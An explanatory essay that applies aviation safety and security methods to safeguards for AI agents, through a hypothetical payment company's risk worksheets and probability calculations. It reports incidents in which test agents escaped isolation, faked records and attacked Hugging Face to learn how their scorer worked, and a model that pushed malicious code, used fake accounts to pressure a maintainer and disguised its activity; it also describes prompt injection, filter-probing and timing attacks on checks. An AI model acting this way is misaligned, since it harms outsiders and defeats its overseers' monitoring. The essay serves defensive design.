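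Written reasoning may also reveal less as models improve. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

This means the payment company's monitor can lose much of its value even if nobody changes it. If the company upgrades the agent and the new model writes down less of its reasoning, the monitor raises fewer alerts, which looks like an improvement in the agent's behaviour. Engineers can work out how often to check an aircraft part because it usually fails at a fairly steady rate, but a monitor may become less effective on the day of an upgrade. The company therefore needs to test the monitor before the new model starts work, even if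 the monitor passed a check recently.

Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that examine the model's internal activity directly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described such monitors as a potentially efficient way to detect deception, but found that the methods then available were not robust or reliable.

A company that uses an unreliable monitor has to allow for its misses as well as its breakdowns. The FAA's limit of 1/1000 concerns how often a protection is out of action, and it assumes that the protection does its job the rest of the time. Suppose a monitor is running 99.9% of the time but catches only 70% of dangerous actions when it runs. It misses

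1 − (0.999 × 0.7) ≈ 0.30

or about 30% of them. Keeping it running without any interruption would leave the result almost unchanged. Such a monitor is still useful, since it stops most of the dangerous actions that reach it, but it reduces the risk by a factor of about three, not a thousand. The payment company would still need its permissions and its refund guard to prevent a catastrophe.

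## Attackers, and models that act against their safeguards

The calculations so far have assumed that failures are not deliberately timed to coincide, as they would be if someone disabled a pump once its standby had broken. The FAA's definitions make the same assumption. Manufacturers must allow for *external events*, such as lightning, ice and bird strikes, but the term does not cover "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". But people constantly attack AI systems, and in July 2026 some AI agents worked around the barriers meant to contain them.

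### How aviation handles attack

Aviation deals with hackers through a separate discipline, *airworthiness security*. In its circular, the FAA refers manufacturers to three industry standards, DO-326 for the process, DO-356 for the methods and DO-355 for keeping aircraft secure in service. The European equivalents are ED-202, ED-203 and ED-204. Engineers work out how an outsider could reach each system, for example through a mechanic's laptop, and classify the possible harm by severity, as in a safety analysis. They have no equivalent of a failure rate for attacks, so they judge how difficult an attack would be and add more protection where the harm would be worse.

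Legal requirements for aviation cybersecurity are fairly recent. EASA has had a cybersecurity rule for new large aircraft designs since 2021. The FAA set such requirements one aircraft at a time, and in August 2024 it proposed a general rule to replace them. Since February 2026, EU law has also required airlines, repair firms and many other aviation organisations to manage their information security risks.

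Separate safety and security analyses can miss attacks that cause the failures safety engineers worry about. *Failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis* (FMVEA), which researchers in Austria proposed in 2014, combines the two analyses on one worksheet. The team lists *threat modes* alongside the failure modes, with the vulnerability that makes each threat mode possible and the *threat agent* who might exploit it. To rate how likely an attack is, the team considers the threat agent's motivation and skill, how easy the system is to reach, and how widely known its technology is.

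The payment company could extend three rows of its worksheet in this way:

| Part | Failure mode | Threat mode | Threat agent | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Returns a superseded refund policy | Returns a page with hidden instructions for the agent | A fraudster posing as a supplier | The tool also searches documents that outsiders send in |
| Permission gate | Gives the agent a key that opens too much | Accepts a stolen key | A thief who finds the key in a public file | The key works from any machine |
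| Automatic tests | Report success without running | Report a success that somebody forged | The agent | The agent can edit the file that holds the results |

A failure and an attack can have the same effect but need different controls. For example, an expiry date removes an old policy page, but not a page that a fraudster submitted this morning. Pan and colleagues also include hostile conditions among the causes in their AI-FMEA, and cite attacks that poison an agent's documents or plant false entries in its memory.

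In the last row, the threat agent is the company's own AI agent. The worksheet can include this case, but its likelihood is hard to rate because an AI agent's apparent motivation may change with the wording of a task, and its skill may jump with the next version of the base model.

### What an attacker does to the arithmetic

If three independent filters each miss 10% of ordinary harmful requests, together they let through 0.1%. An attacker looks for inputs that the filters are more likely to miss. If each filter misses half of those inputs, 12.5% (0.5³) get through the same three filters, which is 125 times the rate for ordinary harmful requests.

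Patience can replace skill. If each try has a 0.1% chance and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The real figure may be lower, because a thousand copies of one trick are not independent attempts, or higher, because an attacker can learn from each refusal. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. Filters leak information similarly if their refusals look different and the attacker can work on one filter at a time. The payment company should therefore send outsiders the same refusal whichever filter stopped them.

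A system with several layers of defence may also have only one that works against a particular attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) reports simulated attacks on an insurer's assistant that answers questions from policy documents and claims notes. In *direct injection*, a user types instructions meant to override the system's own. Four layers cut the success rate of these attacks from 40% to 6.0%. In *indirect injection*, the instructions are inside a document that the assistant retrieves, such as a claims note telling it to approve everything. Only the layer that quarantines retrieved text had an effect on these attacks, reducing their success rate to 4.2%. Together, the four layers also blocked 4.9% of harmless requests.

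These results come from multiplying assumed miss rates. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that multiplying the rates is invalid when layers use the same family of models or handle the same language badly. An attacker can choose the language, so the researchers have students repeat their attack tests in Hindi, Telugu and a Hindi-English mix.

Limits on attempts help, as does blocking attackers after a failed try. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and staff detect and permanently block the attacker after a fraction d of the failed tries. Each try then ends in success, in a block, or in another try. If the attacker never gives up, the chance of eventual success is

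p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Company's response | Each try has a 0.1% chance | Each try has a 12.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Allows 1,000 tries | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| Allows ten tries | 1.0% | 74% |
| Sets no limit, but blocks the attacker after 10% of failed tries | 1.0% | 59% |
| Sets no limit, but blocks the attacker after 90% of failed tries | 0.1% | 14% |

Detection and limits on attempts make a patient but unskilled attacker nearly harmless. They do much less against someone who needs only a few tries, so the filters themselves have to be hard to beat.

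The limit also has to apply to each attacker rather than each account, because someone with 100 accounts and ten tries on each is back to 1,000 tries. A program can make those tries within minutes, so staff who take an hour to respond to the first alert will usually be too late.

### One strong layer or many weak ones

Dung and Mai advised developers to combine alignment techniques that fail for different reasons. One critic objected online that correlations between failures matter little against an intelligent adversary, who can cause failures that would normally be separate to happen together. The critic thought that AI safety should borrow from fields that face such adversaries, and that analyzing correlations might help with today's systems but not with much more powerful ones.

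*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) makes a fuller case for one strong layer. A sufficiently capable attacker can get past any number of weak defences with very little extra effort. A company can't keep out a state's hackers by installing more consumer antivirus software and firewalls. In the comments, Chris Leong compares weak layers to six children standing in front of a tank. OscarD also argues that more layers make the whole system harder to think about, which makes mistakes in the safety argument more likely and gives attackers more to exploit.

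When layers are very weak, it takes many of them to match one strong layer. If each layer independently stops 10% of a skilled attacker's attempts, it takes 44 of them to match a single layer that stops 99%, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.01.

Another commenter, zeshen, replied that safety engineers add a second barrier even when the first is great, because no barrier is perfect. In this view, they are not choosing between many poor barriers and one good one. OscarD answered that limited budgets force a choice. But the essay also supports having many layers, because a layer that cannot stop an attacker may still cause delay, make the attack take more resources or set off an alarm. If six weak layers each have an independent 30% chance of raising an alarm, an attacker who gets past all six has an 88% chance of setting off at least one. People are also often wrong about which layer is strong, because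 even carefully checked software can have an undiscovered flaw.

The critic is right that failure rates from ordinary use do not limit what an attacker can do. Correlations between layers still matter, because an attacker can defeat two layers with one trick if they share a weakness, but otherwise needs two tricks that work in the same attempt. Dung and Mai's table of shared weaknesses is therefore still useful for identifying where one trick could defeat several layers.

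The best candidate for a strong layer is one that does not have to make judgments. If the agent's machine has no connection to the live accounts, no wording will create one, but it is difficult to confirm that no connection exists.

### Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software with known flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents in separate environments with no direct internet access. For these tests, it had switched off the safeguards that its products use to block dangerous cybersecurity work, so that it could measure the models' full ability.

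*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened next. The investigation was for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

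Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and their written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They also put a lot of effort into faking their records because they expected the scorer to check those records for signs of cheating, although OpenAI had not set up that check.

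The agents were not independent of each other, because they all obtained software packages through one internal service that did not keep its users' activity separate. The service was itself a safeguard, since it let agents install software without contacting the public internet, but the agents used it to make contact with each other and to get out of their restricted environment.

As a rough calculation, suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they are isolated, about one will probably escape. If they can share what they find, there is a 70% chance that all 1,200 can escape, because only one has to succeed (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70). Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information, which testing one agent at a time would not have shown.

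OpenAI also had several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents begin leaving one another notes on the shared service. An internal team sees some of this, along with forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test. They decide that they do not need to stop it |
| 5–6 July | After the service breaks down, staff discover that agents had taken control of it. They take it offline and close the routes they know about |
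| 7–8 July | The tests resume, and agents find a new way to exchange messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in and stop the tests |

The alerts worked better than OpenAI's response to them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise in early July that the agents had a message board, or understand why it mattered. The FAA's standard for counting pilots as a safeguard requires them to recognise an alert and act on it in time. By that standard, OpenAI could not have counted its staff as a safeguard.

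OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This is probably the most useful change, because a test should now stop when there is doubt about an alert, whereas in June the test continued. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement knowing what the agents had done. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope of their investigation, so the explanation of why the safeguards failed is OpenAI's own.

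The two reports are also hard to reconcile on one point. Wijk and colleagues found faked command outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although all the fakes they saw were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both can be true if those logs are different from the records OpenAI gave the investigators. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

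### A model that targeted a stranger's project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes testing models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task and its actions affected real people and organisations.

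In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Scientific American reports that when somebody challenged the model, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI discovered the incident through general monitoring of network traffic. Out-Law reports that the institute had never seen such serious unprompted deception of a real person.

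The test lacked a barrier between the simulation and the outside world. Because the model had internet access, the test depended on it to judge what belonged to the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations to see how the model made that judgement. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

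The payment company therefore can't rely on asking its agent whether an action would be harmful, because the agent could answer correctly and still take a harmful action.

The person who stopped the malicious code had no connection to AISI's test, so AISI could not have planned on that person's caution. The fake accounts were also an attack on independence, because a maintainer who sees three people supporting a change may take them for three separate opinions when one agent controls them all. At the payment company, the gate should accept a verdict only if it can confirm which reviewer or person gave it.

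AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, and says it has since improved its security, isolation and monitoring. Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

### Assuming that the agent is hostile

AISI's conclusion is close to the FAA's fail-safe rule, under which engineers assume that any single part will fail. The payment company can likewise assume that its agent will try to cause a catastrophe, without estimating how likely that is. It then has to go through its safeguards again, because some of them work only against mistakes:

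| Safeguard | How a hostile agent might get round it | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer model | A reviewer on the same base model might cooperate with the agent | Assume that it is hostile too |
| Automatic tests | The agent reads the tests and causes harm only where they do not look | Keep some tests where the agent cannot read them |
| Human approver | The agent spreads one harmful change across five that look harmless | Have somebody inspect the combined result |
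| Permission gate | The agent finds a key that an engineer left in a file | Use keys that expire quickly and work from only one machine |
| Refund guard | The agent refunds thousands of genuine purchases that nobody returned | Cap the total paid out per hour |

Even the cap would protect the company less against a hostile agent than against a mistake. The company calculated earlier that a cap of $50,000 an hour would limit the loss to $100,000 if somebody noticed within two hours. Somebody might well notice a mistake that quickly, but a hostile agent could avoid attention by taking only $5,000 an hour, and after 30 days the loss would be $3.6 million. The company would also need to compare all its payments with the bank's records every day, using software that the agent cannot change.

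Tests of a hostile agent are also weaker evidence. In the earlier example, 3,000 test changes without a failure gave an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. That bound holds only if the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use. If it can tell them apart, the tests show only how it behaves when it recognises a test. The company can make its tests harder to recognise, for example by copying real requests, but it cannot be sure that it has succeeded.

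### Where aviation's vocabulary runs out

Aviation's terms still describe much of what went wrong in July. The FAA's definition of a failure covers an agent that leaves its test environment, because the agent is no longer working as intended. Pan and colleagues treat such escapes as reliability failures. They advise against regarding an agent as a moral subject or relying on its values to keep it contained. Engineers can then plan for an escape without deciding whether the agent meant harm.

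The concepts of shared cause and latent failure also apply here. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. The lock was already ineffective, but nobody knew until the new agents tried it. Using a different model did not help, because both groups of agents could reach the same storage. A zonal analysis, which starts from what different parts share, might have found this weakness.

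The vocabulary has no term for adaptation. Unlike a mechanical part, an agent can respond to a fix by looking for a way around it. OpenAI's staff closed the routes they had found on 5 and 6 July, and within days the agents had others. The payment company's procedure for recording failures allows staff to close a report once they have confirmed that the fix works. With an adaptive agent, they should also have someone try to get around the fix before they close the report.

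Concealment undermines the FAA's limit on hidden failures, which multiplies a failure rate by the longest time a failure can go undetected. Suppose the company checks its refund guard every eight hours. A failure at a random moment stays hidden for four hours on average, but an attacker who knows the schedule can disable the guard just after a check and have nearly eight hours every time. There is also no steady failure rate to put into the formula. Checking at unpredictable times removes the attacker's timing advantage, but an agent that recognises that a check is coming can still restore the guard before it starts.

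The FAA's terms also leave out intent, even though the right repair can depend on it. One agent may break into a system because its task is impossible, while another does so because it followed instructions in a fraudster's document. The failure mode and its effects are the same, but removing impossible tasks would stop only the first agent. Wijk and colleagues could study motives because OpenAI gave them the agents' written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this evidence can mislead, since a model that gives invalid justifications for its actions is harder to monitor.
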